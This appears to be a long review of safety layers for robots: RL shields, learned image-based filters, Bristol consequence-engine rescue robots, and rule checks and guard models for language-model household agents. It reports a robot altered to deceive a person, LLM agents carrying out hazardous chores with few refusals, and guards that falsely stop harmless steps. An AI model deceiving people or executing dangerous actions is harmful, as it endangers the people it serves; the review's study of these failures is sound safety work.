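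In one experiment, a simulated car learned to drive clockwise around a block without hitting the walls. It moved 3 pixels per step and could turn by at most 7.5 degrees, so its tightest circle had a radius of about 23 pixels. The shield received a signal when a wall was less than 60 pixels away, which left enough room to turn. Computing the shield took two seconds. The shielded car never crashed and learned faster than the unshielded car, which was still crashing at the end of the simulation.

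An agent trained with a shield may never learn to avoid danger. If the shield replaces an unsafe action with a safe one and the agent gets the reward for the safe one, the agent has no reason to stop choosing the unsafe one. Punishing the agent for each unsafe choice helps, but Alshiekh and colleagues warn that the learned policy can still include unsafe actions. In both cases, the shield has to stay on after training.

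The guarantee also depends on the model of the environment used to build the table. If the model assumes that water enters the tank at no more than 2 litres a second, but it can enter at 3, opening the valve at 93 litres can bring the level to 102. Alshiekh and colleagues accept this dependence as unavoidable, because forbidding dangerous actions requires some idea of when they are dangerous.

*Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) presents software that generates the model automatically from a grid-world game. In one game the agent crosses slippery ground beside lava, and in another an adversary chases it. The designer sets a threshold for the risk that the shield accepts, which makes sense where any step might slip. The software can generate the model because the game's rules are already written in code. A real kitchen has no such code, and it has far too many states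 to list in a table. Ten positions for each of the seven joints in Brunke and colleagues' arm already give ten million combinations, without counting the objects in the kitchen.

### Filters trained on images

Some dangers are easy to recognise but hard to write as a formula. A photograph can show that sweets have spilled out of a bag, but no simple distance measures how close the bag is to spilling. In *Generalizing Safety Beyond Collision-Avoidance via Latent-Space Reachability Analysis*, Nakamura, Peters and Bajcsy (2025) train a filter for such dangers from camera images. They first train a world model, a neural network that compresses images into a list of numbers and predicts how those numbers change after each action. A second network learns from labelled images to score a state as safe or failed.

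The filter then has to find states that look fine but from which failure is inevitable, such as the moment after the arm has yanked the bottom of the bag upwards. It calculates a value *V* for each state *s*:

*V*(*s*) = min{ℓ(*s*), max over actions of *V*(*s*′)}

Here ℓ is the second network's score, which is negative after a failure, and *s*′ is the state that follows an action. *V* is negative if the failure has already happened or if every available action leads to a state with negative *V*. When *V* drops to zero, the filter takes over and chooses the action with the highest value.

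In the simplest test, a simulated car drives at a fixed 1 m/s and turns at up to 1.25 radians per second, so its tightest circle has a radius of 0.8 m. If it heads straight for the centre of a round obstacle with a radius of 0.5 m, it can no longer avoid a crash once it is within about 1.02 m of the centre, when it is still 0.52 m from the obstacle's edge.

The learned monitor had an F1 score of 0.984, where 1 means no missed hazards or false alarms. The filter cut safety failures by 63.6% compared with the unprotected motion program, so more than a third remained. On a real arm, the filter also kept a human operator from spilling the sweets, but this was a demonstration without failure counts.

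A later paper, *How to Train Your Latent Control Barrier Function* (2025), shows a filter of this type that prevented a spill but also stopped the arm from lifting the bag (a false stop). It also explains that such filters step in late because their networks are trained only to separate safe images from failed ones. This training does little to make a risky state score lower than a comfortable one, so the scores don't distinguish better actions from worse ones until failure is close. The paper proposes training a score that falls gradually as danger approaches.

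A filter that receives the exact state of the scene can also help train one for a robot with poorer sensors. In *Distilling Privileged Control Barrier Functions into RGB-Only Safety Filters*, the first filter acts as a teacher, and a second filter, the student, learns to copy its corrections from colour images alone. If a person is hidden behind a cupboard, the teacher can still react, but the student has no image of them. In three simulated tasks, *Towards General Language-Conditioned Latent Safety Filters* (2026) gives an image-based filter its rule in words, such as which of three objects the arm must not touch. This is much narrower than a rule about burning children, but changing the rule need not require training a new filter.

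### What happens to the guarantee when *h* is learned

The proof that a robot stays safe holds only if every state has a permitted command. A designer can check this when *h* is a simple formula, but a neural network has thousands or millions of adjustable numbers, and training tests it only on examples. The slope of the network's output matters as much as its value. If a network gives the correct *h* at 0.75 m from a person but only half the correct slope, the filter lets the robot approach at 0.4 m/s instead of 0.2 m/s.

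Nakamura and colleagues acknowledge that even a perfect solution would assure safety only relative to the data used to train the world model and the failure detector. If those data contain no open cups, the filter has no basis for predicting how one spills.

The filter in *Learning Reachability-Based Safety Representations for Real-Time Robot Navigation* (2026) uses a learned safety function whose accuracy is "measured rather than certified". When the filter cannot find a permitted command, a slack variable lets it break the safety condition with a penalty. This is practical because the robot always receives a command, but that command may be unsafe. An operator would want a log of every time the filter used the slack.

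Checking the learned function mathematically can preserve a strict guarantee. *Learning Control Barrier Functions with Deterministic Safety Guarantees* (2025) adjusts a function until it passes such a check at every point, not just at the training examples. However, the set of states it certifies can be empty, in which case the guarantee still holds but has no practical use.

In *Tunable Real-Time Safety Filters via Set-Based Control Barrier Functions*, Wabersich, Berkel and colleagues (2025) prove that a filter is safe, then use learning only to speed it up. The proof covers the slower exact version but not the learned approximation. A robot could use the learned version to propose a command and the exact conditions to check it, if it also had a safe command to fall back on.

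A safety guarantee can also be probabilistic. In *Bayesian Safety Guarantees for Port-Hamiltonian Systems with Learned Energy Functions*, Leung and Paré (2025) learn a machine's energy from data and allow separately for errors in the safety function and in the predicted motion. If each allowance has a 5% chance of being too small, the guarantee holds with at least 90% probability, whether or not the errors are related. They tested this on a mass on a spring, which is much simpler than a robot arm in a kitchen. The probability is also valid only if their statistical assumptions about the energy are correct.

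Without a proof, the evidence for safety has to come from tests, and good results on one task may not hold on another. Chen and Nan (2026), in *Closed-loop Real-time Safety Critic as Guardrail in Robotics*, trained a network to estimate the risk of each action just before a robot carries it out. Their system accepts low-risk actions, adjusts moderately risky ones and hands control to a recovery program when a collision seems likely. In 100 trials with a simulated arm reaching past an obstacle, it reduced the collision rate from 70% to zero, though with that many trials the true rate could still be as high as about 3%. In a large simulated maze, the same approach reduced the collision rate only from 65% to 41%.

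## The Bristol robots that simulate consequences before they act

Alan Winfield, a professor at the Bristol Robotics Laboratory in England, and his colleagues built a safety layer that can make a robot drop its own task to protect a person from something other than the robot. Before each action, the layer simulates what would happen to the robot and to the person under every option. A motion filter can keep a robot from hurting somebody, but it would let a café robot stand still while a toddler walked towards an open cellar hatch, because standing still breaks no limit on speed or distance.

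In all of these experiments, another robot stood in for the person. In *Towards an Ethical Robot*, Winfield, Blum and Liu (2014) used palm-sized wheeled robots called e-pucks in an arena of 2.2 by 1.8 metres. One robot, the rescuer, drove towards a goal. Another, the stand-in, headed straight for a hole 60 cm square. The hole existed only in software, and the stand-in could not detect it.

### The simulation loop

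The researchers call the simulating part a consequence engine. It runs alongside the robot's ordinary controller and repeats these steps every half-second:

1. Overhead cameras measure where each robot is and which way it is heading, and the engine copies this into a simulator.
2. The engine lists the options. It lays a grid of 6 by 5 points over a one-metre square around the hole and the goal, and each point is a place the rescuer could drive to. Some points lie inside the hole.
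3. For each option, the simulator runs 10 seconds ahead. It drives the rescuer towards the chosen point and moves the stand-in in a straight line at its present speed.
4. The engine scores the danger to each robot.
5. A rule compares the scores, and the controller carries out the winning option until the next round.

The simulator runs about 600 times faster than real time, so in half a second it can simulate 30 options for 10 seconds each. In 10 seconds the stand-in travels 70 cm and the rescuer at most a metre. The simulator needs more computing power than an e-puck has, so it runs on a laptop connected by Wi-Fi.

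An article on the robotics site Robohub describes the engine as a governor that tells the robot what not to do. In a rescue, this is almost the same as telling the robot what to do, because the engine rules out every option but one.

### How harm scores interrupt a task

Winfield and colleagues explain the rule using four options and a scale from 0 (safe) to 10 (fatal), on which a low-speed collision scores 4.

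| Rescuer's option | Harm to rescuer | Harm to person | Predicted result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ahead and left | 0 | 10 | Rescuer passes the hole, person falls in |
| Straight ahead | 10 | 10 | Both fall in |
| Ahead and right | 4 | 4 | They collide before the person reaches the hole |
| Stand still | 0 | 10 | Person falls in |

The rescuer first compares the person's scores. If they are the same for every option, it takes the option that is safest for itself. Otherwise it takes the option with the lowest harm to the person, however dangerous that is for itself. Here it turns right and risks a collision, although going left would put it at no risk. Once the person is out of danger, their scores are equal again and the rescuer goes back to its task. It also goes back if the person will fall in whatever it does, because then every option scores 10 for the person.

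Adding the two columns would give the same answer here, since turning right totals 8 and the next best options total 10. But if the collision were worse for the rescuer and scored 7, turning right would total 11, and a robot that minimised the total would let the person fall.

The e-pucks ran a numerical version of the rule. One function draws the rescuer towards its goal, and a stronger one, active only when danger is imminent, draws it towards the robot in danger. The rescuer adds the two functions' values and picks the point with the best total. Dennis, Fisher and Winfield (2015) note in *Towards Verifiably Ethical Robot Behaviour* that, with suitable weights, such a total behaves like the strict ordering.

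The rule resembles the First Law in Isaac Asimov's robot stories, which forbids a robot to injure a human or to let one come to harm through inaction. Winfield and colleagues don't claim that an ethicist would call the robot ethical.

### One stand-in, then two

In the first series of runs, the rescuer was alone and avoided the hole every time. In the second, it also had to save a stand-in, and it succeeded in every run. The paper does not give the number of runs in either series. The rescue works because the stand-in steers away from obstacles, so the rescuer only has to get in its way. A person might walk around the robot and continue towards the hole.

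For the third series, the researchers added a second stand-in and started both at the same distance from the hole. Winfield (2014), in *on internal models part 2 ethical robot*, a blog post, gives the counts for the 33 runs:

| Result | Runs | Share |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Both saved | 3 | 9% |
| One saved | 16 | 48% |
| Neither saved | 14 | 42% |

The rescuer therefore saved 22 of the 66 stand-ins. Winfield says it clearly had time to save one in the runs where it saved neither. If that was true of every run, a robot that picked one stand-in at random and stuck with it would have saved at least 33.

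Videos of the failures show the rescuer starting towards one stand-in, turning towards the other and reaching neither in time, which Winfield calls dithering. The engine does not store its last decision. It scores the options again every half-second, and when the two rescues score almost equally, a small change in position can reverse the choice. In one run the engine had detected the danger to both stand-ins by 5.7 seconds. By 10.5 seconds, after time for about ten more decisions, the rescuer could no longer save either.

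The successes depended largely on luck. No two runs began in exactly the same way, so sometimes the engine detected danger to one stand-in first, and the rescuer had already committed to saving it when the engine detected danger to the other.

Winfield and colleagues left out a rule for choosing which of the two to rescue because they thought ethicists, not engineers, should write it. That is a good reason not to rank people, but requiring the robot to finish a rescue it has started doesn't involve ranking anyone. A reader of the blog quoted a passage from Asimov's *The Robots of Dawn* in which robots choose at random in an exact tie and then stick to that choice.

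### Humanoid robots that also take orders

In *An architecture for ethical robots inspired by the simulation theory of cognition*, Vanderelst and Winfield (2017) moved the idea to two NAO robots, humanoids about 60 cm tall. The arena had two small tables, and the researchers labelled one dangerous in each experiment. The stand-in walked at about 3 cm/s and the rescuer at 8 cm/s, so the rescuer had time to get in front.

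This version considers far fewer options. The engine uses the direction of the stand-in's gaze to infer which table the stand-in is walking to. It then tests both tables as destinations for the rescuer, along with three points on the stand-in's predicted path, and drops any point the rescuer can't reach before the stand-in. It repeats this about once a second.

The stand-in could also give spoken orders, so the scoring had to rank human safety above obedience and obedience above the robot's own safety. Four experiments tested that ranking:

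| Stand-in | Order to the rescuer | What the rescuer did |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Stood still | None | Abandoned its dangerous destination for the safe one |
| Stood still | Go to the dangerous table | Obeyed |
| Walked towards danger | None | Blocked the way, then resumed its task |
| Walked towards danger | Go to the safe table | Blocked the way first, then obeyed |

The paper plots five trials of each experiment, and the rescuer behaved as intended in all five. That result is still compatible with a failure rate of up to 45%.

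Vanderelst and Winfield also tried to prevent needless switching by having the engine impose a new action only if its score beats the next best by at least 0.2, but the robot still dithered. Winfield (2018), in *Experiments in Artificial Theory of Mind*, calls it "pathologically indecisive". He reports five humanoid trials that used the same code and had two stand-ins in danger. In three of them, the rescuer set off towards one and then turned to the other.

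The shape of the score may be part of the reason. If *d* is the predicted final distance from the danger in metres, the safety score is

*s* = 1/(1 + e^(−10(*d* − 0.25)))

The score is 0.08 at the danger itself, 0.5 at 25 cm and 0.92 at 50 cm. Around 25 cm, an error of 8 cm in the predicted stopping point changes the score by 0.2, enough to cancel the margin. The margin also depends only on how the options compare with one another, so it doesn't favour a rescue that has already begun. Adding a bonus for the current rescue would be a more direct remedy.

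### What a proof can cover

Dennis and colleagues rebuilt the e-puck experiment as a program on a 5-by-5 grid so that software could check every possible course of events. They proved that a person never falls into the hole if the robot detects the danger and has a safe path to them. But in the same grid, the second of two people fell in with a probability of 0.719. The robot's first move always took it to the far corner, which left the hole between it and that person.

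They also tested the choice rule alone, without the grid, on every combination of four possible outcomes for each of four actions (2¹⁶ = 65,536 cases). The rule never picked an action that would drop a person into the hole unless all the others would too. People can still fall in most of the time, even though the rule is correct, because it compares only the options available at that moment. The engine simulates one action at a time, so it cannot detect that a harmless move now will make a rescue impossible later.

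In *On Proactive, Transparent and Verifiable Ethical Reasoning for Robots*, Bremner, Dennis and colleagues later replaced the combined score with an ordered list of comparisons. Their robot compares two options first by how close each leaves the person to danger, then by progress towards the robot's objective, then by danger to the robot. If both options are past a threshold, such as keeping the person more than 1.5 metres from danger, the robot treats them as equal and moves on to the next comparison.

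A planner in the safety layer also proposes interception points, but only when every ordinary option leaves the person too close to danger. If there is plenty of time, the robot prefers a point where it will arrive well before the person, which allows for errors in the prediction. If time is short, it prefers the shortest walk, because a humanoid may fall over on the way.

The robot records, with timestamps, the options it considered, their scores and the rule that decided between them. Such a log would have helped after the restaurant and pavement accidents. Bremner and colleagues report one representative trial per experiment, each with a single stand-in, so their results don't show whether the dithering still happens.

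### Hazards on a map and people in straight lines

The biggest weakness is that somebody has to tell the robot where the danger is. The hole is a square on a stored map, and Winfield and colleagues acknowledge that their robot cannot respond to changes in its surroundings. For the humanoids, the danger is a labelled table. With the rule "do not let a child be burnt", this approach might work for a stove that never moves, but not for a cup of tea someone has just put down. Winfield told Elektor Magazine that a practical version was still a long way off and would need better sensing. The object labelling used by Brunke and colleagues' robot arm could supply part of what is missing, since it turns camera images into named objects with positions.

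People are also much harder to predict than the robots that stand in for them. Winfield and colleagues reply that the engine corrects its straight-line forecast every half-second, so errors shrink as the rescuer gets closer. That is true for an e-puck, which moves 3.5 cm between updates, but a person walking at 1.4 m/s moves 70 cm in that time. The engine would have to run 40 times a second to keep the person's movement between updates to 3.5 cm.

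Straight-line forecasts can still help robots avoid people. *Simulation-Based Internal Models for Safer Robots* (2018) reports tests of a robot that simulates the others around it. In one experiment, it drove down a corridor among five randomly moving robots. According to Winfield, the chance of one coming too close fell to zero, though the route was slightly longer. When two robots that ran these simulations approached each other, four runs out of five went smoothly. In the fifth, each predicted that the other would go straight on, both turned the same way, and they moved from side to side in each other's way, as people sometimes do on pavements.

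A robot needs a more reliable forecast for a rescue than for avoidance, because colliding with someone needlessly can hurt them, while a needless detour does little harm. The scoring rule treats each predicted outcome as certain. If the scores measured harm on a common scale, a collision scoring 4 would be worth causing only when the chance of a fall scoring 10 was above 40%. The engine runs only one simulation per option, so it can't estimate that chance. The score of 4 may also be too low for a frail care home resident, who could break a hip if a robot stepped into her path.

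In some experiments, Winfield's team let the rescuer call out "danger!" before stepping in. If the stand-in answered "ok, understood", the rescuer reclassified it as responsible and left it alone. This respects an adult's choice and would prevent many false rescues, since most people who walk towards a stove intend to cook. However, a four-year-old can also say "ok" without understanding the danger.

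Another objection is that a robot following a programmed rule isn't ethical at all. Robohub's *how ethical is your ethical robot* replies by claiming only that the robot takes one kind of moral consideration into account, namely consequences. Whether the robot is called ethical hardly matters for a safety layer, as long as nobody takes the label as evidence that it will behave well in other situations.

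### One changed line of code

A machine that can predict what will help a person can also predict what will hurt them. *The Dark Side of Ethical Robots* (Vanderelst and Winfield, 2016) demonstrated this with two NAO robots, a helper and a stand-in for a person, and two floor buttons, one right and one wrong. Only the helper is given the right answer. It can do nothing, walk to either button or point at either one, and its engine assumes that the stand-in will go wherever the helper points.

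The engine scores each option with the same curve as before, using the final distance from the wrong button. The researchers then changed the line of code that decides whose score counts:

| What the helper maximises | Stand-in heads for the wrong button | Stand-in heads for the right button |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The stand-in's score | Points to the right button | Does nothing |
| Its own score | Goes to the right button itself | Goes to the right button itself |
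| Minus the stand-in's score | Does nothing | Points to the wrong button |

The third helper gains nothing when the stand-in loses, yet a minus sign is enough to make it mislead the stand-in. The researchers obtained each behaviour in repeated runs.

Vanderelst and Winfield conclude that engineering alone cannot prevent misuse. They consider making robots check their rules with a secure server and shut down if the check fails, but expect determined designers or hackers to bypass this safeguard. They want laws that hold people responsible for what robots do.

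The argument is sound, though it also applies to much simpler safety layers. Reversing the sign of a motion filter's safety function would drive an arm towards people, and programming a robot to chase someone doesn't require an ethical layer. The ethical layer adds a model of the person. The deceptive helper succeeds because its engine accounts for people's trust in its pointing, so the danger grows as such models improve.

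The same change could also happen by accident, through a programming mistake. A check like the one Dennis and colleagues ran on the choice rule should catch a reversed sign before the robot is switched on. Limiting the layer to stopping the robot would also reduce the damage if the layer went wrong, but it could then no longer send the robot to block someone's path to a hole.

### Replacing the simulator with a learned world model

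The Bristol team used an existing simulator but programmed its model of the arena in advance. This is feasible for a flat floor with one hole, but not for a kitchen. The image-based filters of 2025 and 2026 in the previous section use a learned world model instead. Nakamura and colleagues' filter also learns what a failure looks like, so nobody has to mark the danger on a map.

The filter's value function also covers a longer time horizon than the Bristol engine, and the robot in the grid world needed that longer horizon before it drove to the far corner.

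In principle, the same mathematics covers harm through inaction. If the failure were defined as "the child reaches the hatch", the value would fall as she approached, even while the robot stood still, and the filter would take over when the value reached zero. Zero marks the last moment when a rescue is possible, so a robot that had to cross a room would need a generous margin.

Nakamura and colleagues tested their filter on a simulated car and a bag of sweets, neither of which moves on its own. For a rescue, the world model would have to learn how people move towards dangers they haven't noticed and how they react when a robot gets in the way. Researchers can't collect that data by letting people walk into holes. They could film actors, but actors know where the hole is and probably don't walk like someone who doesn't.

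## Household agents in simulation: checking each step of a plan

In a simulated household test, the agent is a language model that receives a chore, such as cooking a potato, and writes the steps: find the potato, pick it up, put it in the pan, switch on the stove. Other software turns each step into movements, and the simulator updates the state of every object involved. A safety check between the language model and that software can examine each step before the agent carries it out.

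Simulated household agents choose among actions on objects, whereas the Bristol rescuer chose among places to drive to. Most of the danger comes from combinations of objects, such as a fork in a microwave or water near a power strip.

### Dangerous chores without a check

*SafeAgentBench* (Yin, Pang and colleagues, 2024) contains 750 tasks for the AI2-THOR simulator, of which 450 are hazardous and 300 are harmless tasks of similar length. Most of the hazardous tasks state the action explicitly, such as breaking a vase. Fifty are long chores with a safety requirement in the middle, such as cooking a potato, turning the burner off within two steps of turning it on, and then watering a plant.

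Nine agent designs used GPT-4 as the planner in the tests. The most cautious refused 10% of the 300 spelled-out hazardous tasks, and six designs refused none. Judged by the final state of the objects, the agents completed between 16% and 60% of these tasks. The design that completed 16% refused none of them, so its low score wasn't due to caution. It also left 96% of the long chores unfinished, so a better planner would probably make it more dangerous. Replacing GPT-4 with any of three open models changed the average refusal rate by less than 3 percentage points.

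The agents refused more often when the wording named the harm. A separate set of 100 tasks describes each hazard at four levels of abstraction, from "Causing harm to property" down to putting eggs in a microwave and turning it on. The highest refusal rate on this set was 32%. This is consistent with the difficulty of grounding, since a model can refuse a task that mentions an "explosion" and still not connect explosions with microwaving an egg.

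The best design finished 70% of the long chores safely and 11% unsafely, according to the paper's results table, but the summary gives 50% as the best safe score.

*RoboSafe* (2025) repeated the spelled-out tasks with GPT-4o as the planner. Three agent designs carried out 84% of them on average and refused about 2%. One of those designs had completed 42% in the earlier tests, but those tests used a different planner and counted results differently, so the higher figure isn't evidence that agents became more dangerous.

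*IS-Bench* (2025) gives agents harmless instructions in rooms that contain hazards. It has 161 scenarios with 388 risks, according to *EMBGUARD* (Choi, Kwon and colleagues, 2026). In one, the agent has to clean a kitchen sink that has an electric blender in it, and it should lift the blender out before wiping. For *HomeGuard* (2026), Lu, Zhou and colleagues ran IS-Bench with Qwen3-VL-8B-Thinking, an open vision-language model, as the planner. It finished 61% of the chores but only 30% of all the chores safely, so about half of the chores it finished broke a safety condition.

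The tests give different explanations for why agents fail. *IS-Bench* attributes failure mainly to agents not noticing the risk. AGENTSAFE, which has 45 scenarios, 1,350 hazardous tasks and 9,900 instructions, scores perception, planning and execution separately. According to the survey *Vision-Language-Action Safety* (2026), it shows that many agents perceive hazards but plan unsafely anyway. If an agent already has the information, a separate safety check only has to use it to block the unsafe action, but if the agent lacks it, the check needs better perception than the agent has.

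Azeem and colleagues, from Carnegie Mellon University and King's College London, examined how language models judge harmful robot tasks. Obi, Venkatesh and colleagues (2026), in *Pre-Execution Safety Gate & Task Safety Contracts for LLM-Controlled Robot Systems*, summarise the finding: the models routinely failed to reject dangerous or unlawful instructions.

All these scores come from models released in 2025 or earlier. Planners that use 2026 models may do better, but the scores above give no evidence either way.

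### From a sentence to a blocked step

One kind of check uses safety rules written in temporal logic, a notation for what must always or never happen and in what order. *Plug in the Safety Chip* (Yang, Raman and colleagues, 2023) describes an early version for agents run by language models. One such rule could be "never leave the stove on when leaving the kitchen", though this example isn't from the paper.

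The first step is to choose facts that the software can mark true or false at every moment. This rule needs two:

- *k*: the robot is in the kitchen
- *s*: the stove is on

Temporal logic adds a few symbols for time. G means "always", X means "at the next step" and U means "until". With ¬ for "not", ∧ for "and" and → for "if … then", the rule becomes:

G((*k* ∧ X¬*k*) → ¬*s*)

In words, whenever the robot is in the kitchen at one step and somewhere else at the next, the stove is off at the first step.

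Software then converts the formula into an automaton, a small table that tracks how close the robot is to breaking the rule:

| Present state | Next: in kitchen, stove on | Next: in kitchen, stove off | Next: robot elsewhere |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Clear | Cooking | Clear | Clear |
| Cooking | Cooking | Clear | Violation |

Suppose a robot has to boil an egg and take it to someone in the living room. The planner proposes to walk to the kitchen, put the pan on the stove, switch the stove on, wait, put the egg in a bowl and carry the bowl to the living room. Switching the stove on moves the automaton from "clear" to "cooking", and it stays there while the robot waits and puts the egg in the bowl. Before the last step, the check predicts that the robot would leave the kitchen. Leaving while the automaton is in "cooking" leads to "violation", so the check blocks the step.

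Blocking alone might not help, because the planner could propose the same step again. Yang and colleagues therefore send the planner an error message with the broken rule and the reason. If the planner responds with "switch off the stove", the automaton returns to "clear" and the robot can leave. The automaton alone decides whether a step breaks a rule, and a language model writes the explanation.

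A language model also translates the rules into formulas. It finds the phrases that refer to things, matches each one to a fact in a fixed vocabulary, translates the sentence with placeholders for those phrases, and puts the facts back. Because the translation can be wrong, Yang and colleagues require a person who knows the notation to check every formula. They cite evidence that even experts find checking a formula easier than writing one.

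They tested the system on 20 chores in the VirtualHome simulator, with five rules for each chore, and compared it with an agent that had the same rules in its prompt. They report that the system kept strictly to its rules. They also ran it on real robots.

### What the formula misses

The stove rule could also reasonably be translated as the shorter formula G(*s* → *k*), which means that whenever the stove is on, the robot is in the kitchen. Both formulas give the same result for the egg, but they differ if a parent starts cooking while the robot is in the living room, because the robot then violates the shorter one without doing anything. Under the longer formula, if the robot goes into the kitchen to fetch a spoon while the parent is cooking, it can't leave until someone switches the stove off. A better rule needs to include whether a responsible adult is at the stove, which is much harder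 to detect than a switch position.

Neither formula covers what happens after the stove is turned off. The burner can stay hot for several minutes, enough to burn a child, and the robot may leave the kitchen at once. A rule about burns would have to include temperature, and the robot would need some way to measure it.

Matching words to objects can also go wrong. In one of Yang and colleagues' examples, the rule is not to pick up a pie before putting fish in the fridge, but the printed formula forbids picking up the pie until the salmon is in the freezer. That may only reflect the objects in the simulator's vocabulary, but in a home with both appliances, the check would still block the robot from picking up the pie after it had correctly put the fish in the fridge.

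Even a perfect formula depends on accurate information. In VirtualHome, the simulator supplies the location and state of every object. A real robot must use a camera to tell whether the stove is on, and an induction hob may look the same either way. If the detector misses a lit stove 5% of the time, the robot leaves it on 5% of the time, and its log shows no violation. If the detector mistakes a cold stove for a lit one, the robot will stay in the kitchen for no reason.

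Some rules don't make clear when a safety check should block an action. Yang and colleagues, for example, use a rule that the agent must close the fridge if it has opened it. The agent could always close the door later, so the check can only step in when the agent tries to finish with the door open. A deadline solves this, but these systems measure deadlines in steps rather than seconds. "Turn off the burner within two steps" allows much more heat if one of those steps is waiting for a stew to cook.

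Rules can also combine to trap the robot. Suppose a second rule forbids touching the stove while a child is in the kitchen. If a child walks in while the stove is on, the robot is not allowed to switch it off or leave. Shielding searches for such traps in advance, but it requires a model of when children walk in.

### A gate that can ask a question

Obi and colleagues object that a check based on fixed rules catches only what its designers thought of. Their system, SafeGate, starts with the instruction, before there is a plan. One command they mention is to bring hot coffee to the speaker's daughter.

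A language model receives the command, a description of the scene, what is known about the person being served, and the robot's abilities. It checks for physical, psychological, operational and after-the-fact hazards at three levels: the task itself, the specific room and the specific person. That makes 12 questions for every command. The model must also list missing information, such as the daughter's age if nobody has stated it.

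Next, the software matches each hazard to a template in a library that Obi and colleagues wrote with the ISO standard for personal care robots as a guide. Fixed rules then decide:

- A severe hazard that nothing can prevent leads to rejection, as with a command to throw a knife at someone.
- A critical unknown leads to a question. So does a severe hazard that may or may not be preventable.
- A hazard without a template sends the command back to the user, who has to create one.
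- Anything else goes ahead.

An approved command gets a contract with three kinds of condition. Invariants must hold throughout, guards must hold before particular actions, and abort conditions stop the robot at once. The stove rule becomes a guard requiring the stove to be off before the robot leaves the kitchen. An automated solver called Z3 checks the planned steps against the contract, and a monitor checks each step again as the robot carries it out.

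A guard on picking up the pie would check whether the fish is in the fridge now. The fish formula stays satisfied once the fish has been there, even if someone later takes it out. The guard is probably closer to what the speaker meant, though it isn't temporal logic as such.

Obi and colleagues tested the decision stage on 230 commands and compared it with two language models and two earlier safety systems.

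| System | Safe commands accepted | Unsafe commands accepted | Ambiguous commands sent back |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| SafeGate | 92.8% | 0% | 28.3% |
| GPT-4o with a safety prompt | 51.8% | 0% | 91.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash with a safety prompt | 12.0% | 0% | 71.7% |
| SELP | 85.5% | 26.0% | Cannot ask |
| RoboGuard | 74.7% | 39.0% | Cannot ask |

SafeGate did best on clear commands. It accepted none of the 100 unsafe commands in the test, but the true acceptance rate could be as high as about 3%. The same team wrote the templates and assembled the test, which probably helped.

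The last column shows that when the right answer was to ask, SafeGate decided without asking in about seven cases out of ten. That is a serious weakness for the coffee command, where the right response depends on whether the daughter is 4 or 34. GPT-4o asked far more often, but it also sent back nearly half of the safe commands.

RoboGuard's results show how much a score depends on the test. Its developers report that, when people deliberately tried to misuse a robot, it cut the share of unsafe plans carried out from 92% to under 2.5%. In this test, it accepted 39% of the unsafe commands, many of which are dangerous only because of the person or room involved.

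SafeGate's final rule is its weakest point. If the language model doesn't list a hazard, no template applies, nothing triggers a question and the command goes ahead. The fixed rules make decisions repeatable, but they can't detect a hazard that the model missed.

After any violation, the monitor halts the robot and rejects every later action so that the planner can't override the stop. If the robot is about to leave the kitchen with the stove on, the halt keeps it in the kitchen but also prevents it from switching the stove off. A contract for hot equipment would need an exception that lets the robot reach a safe state.

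### Three guard models

A guard model doesn't need a handwritten formula for every combination of objects. RoboSafe, HomeGuard and EMBGuard divide the work in different ways.

RoboSafe uses Gemini 2.5 Flash, a general vision-language model, with no additional training. It gives the model the current scene, the recent steps and the proposed action. RoboSafe's memory starts with eight worked examples from SafeAgentBench. For each proposed action, it retrieves the three most similar entries, with 60% of the similarity score based on the action and 40% on the situation. The model then writes a short Python test, such as a check that the robot isn't holding a knife, fork or hammer, and ordinary software runs it. RoboSafe also writes rules about the order of actions, including one that the agent must turn off a stove within a set number of steps.

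The memory grows as the guard works. A new entry is added if its code runs without an error, but that code may still test the wrong thing. A bad judgement could then serve as an example for later ones. *RoboSafe* reports that most of the generated tests are already correct, which implies that some are not.

HomeGuard receives one image and the whole instruction. It first draws boxes around the objects the robot will handle and any background objects that could make the task dangerous, then gives a verdict. If the instruction is to heat food in the microwave, the objects to be handled might include a metal bowl. Lu and colleagues trained it on 10,257 unsafe and 5,710 safe scenes, which they made by editing photographs of real rooms. Many scenes come in pairs that differ only in the hazard, so one might show a metal bowl and the other a ceramic one.

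The boxes mainly reduce false stops. The smaller version of HomeGuard caught 90% of hazards and wrongly flagged 22% of safe scenes. When Lu and colleagues trained it without the reward for accurate boxes, it caught slightly more hazards but wrongly flagged 42% of safe scenes.

EMBGuard receives an image and a single action. Choi and colleagues trained it on 15,100 image-action pairs showing synthetic rooms. They varied the hazard and the action separately, which is a sensible way to teach a model that danger depends on what the robot does. For example, watering a plant above a power strip is risky, but moving the power strip is safe, and so is watering the plant when there is no power strip.

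| | RoboSafe | HomeGuard (8B) | EMBGuard (4B) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Input | Scene, recent steps, next action | Image and instruction | Image and next action |
| Training data | None; eight starting examples | 15,967 edited photographs | 15,100 synthetic pairs |
| Main test | SafeAgentBench tasks | 784 edited photographs | 329 real photographs |
| Hazards caught | Dangerous tasks carried out fell from 84% to 5% | 91% | 54% of all verdicts correct |
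| False stops | Safe tasks completed fell from 96% to 89% | 13% | 38.5% of safe steps on IS-Bench |
| Delay | 0.02 s added, as reported | About 10 s | 0.7 s |

The columns can't be read as a ranking because the tests differ. SafeAgentBench comes closest to a shared test. HomeGuard, which was trained without any simulator images, caught 81% of the benchmark's hazards and wrongly flagged 31% of its safe tasks. RoboSafe's starting examples came from SafeAgentBench itself.

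EMBGuard's 54% looks especially poor because 179 of the 329 test photographs show a risky action, so a guard that always answered "risky" would score 54.4% if the score is plain accuracy. The much larger GPT-5.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro scored only 55.8% and 58.4%, while people scored 85.6% on a sample of 40. On synthetic images like those in its training data, EMBGuard scored 71%. Choi and colleagues correctly describe EMBGuard as competitive with the larger models, but none of them would be much use as a guard on photographs like these.

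RoboSafe's agent took 0.15 seconds per step with the guard and 0.13 without it. A call to a large vision-language model normally takes much longer than the added 0.02 seconds, so that figure probably leaves the call out. HomeGuard's 10-second delay is calculated from a reported speed of about 0.1 judgements per second. That delay might be acceptable once at the start of a chore, but a toddler can cross the room in 10 seconds and make the image out of date.

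### A false stop at every step

A guard that checks every step has many chances to interrupt a harmless chore. If EMBGuard wrongly flags 38.5% of safe steps and its errors are independent, it lets a harmless five-step chore finish uninterrupted only 9% of the time (0.615⁵). GPT-5.1 wrongly flagged 29% of safe steps on the same test, so under the same assumption it would let 18% of such chores finish uninterrupted.

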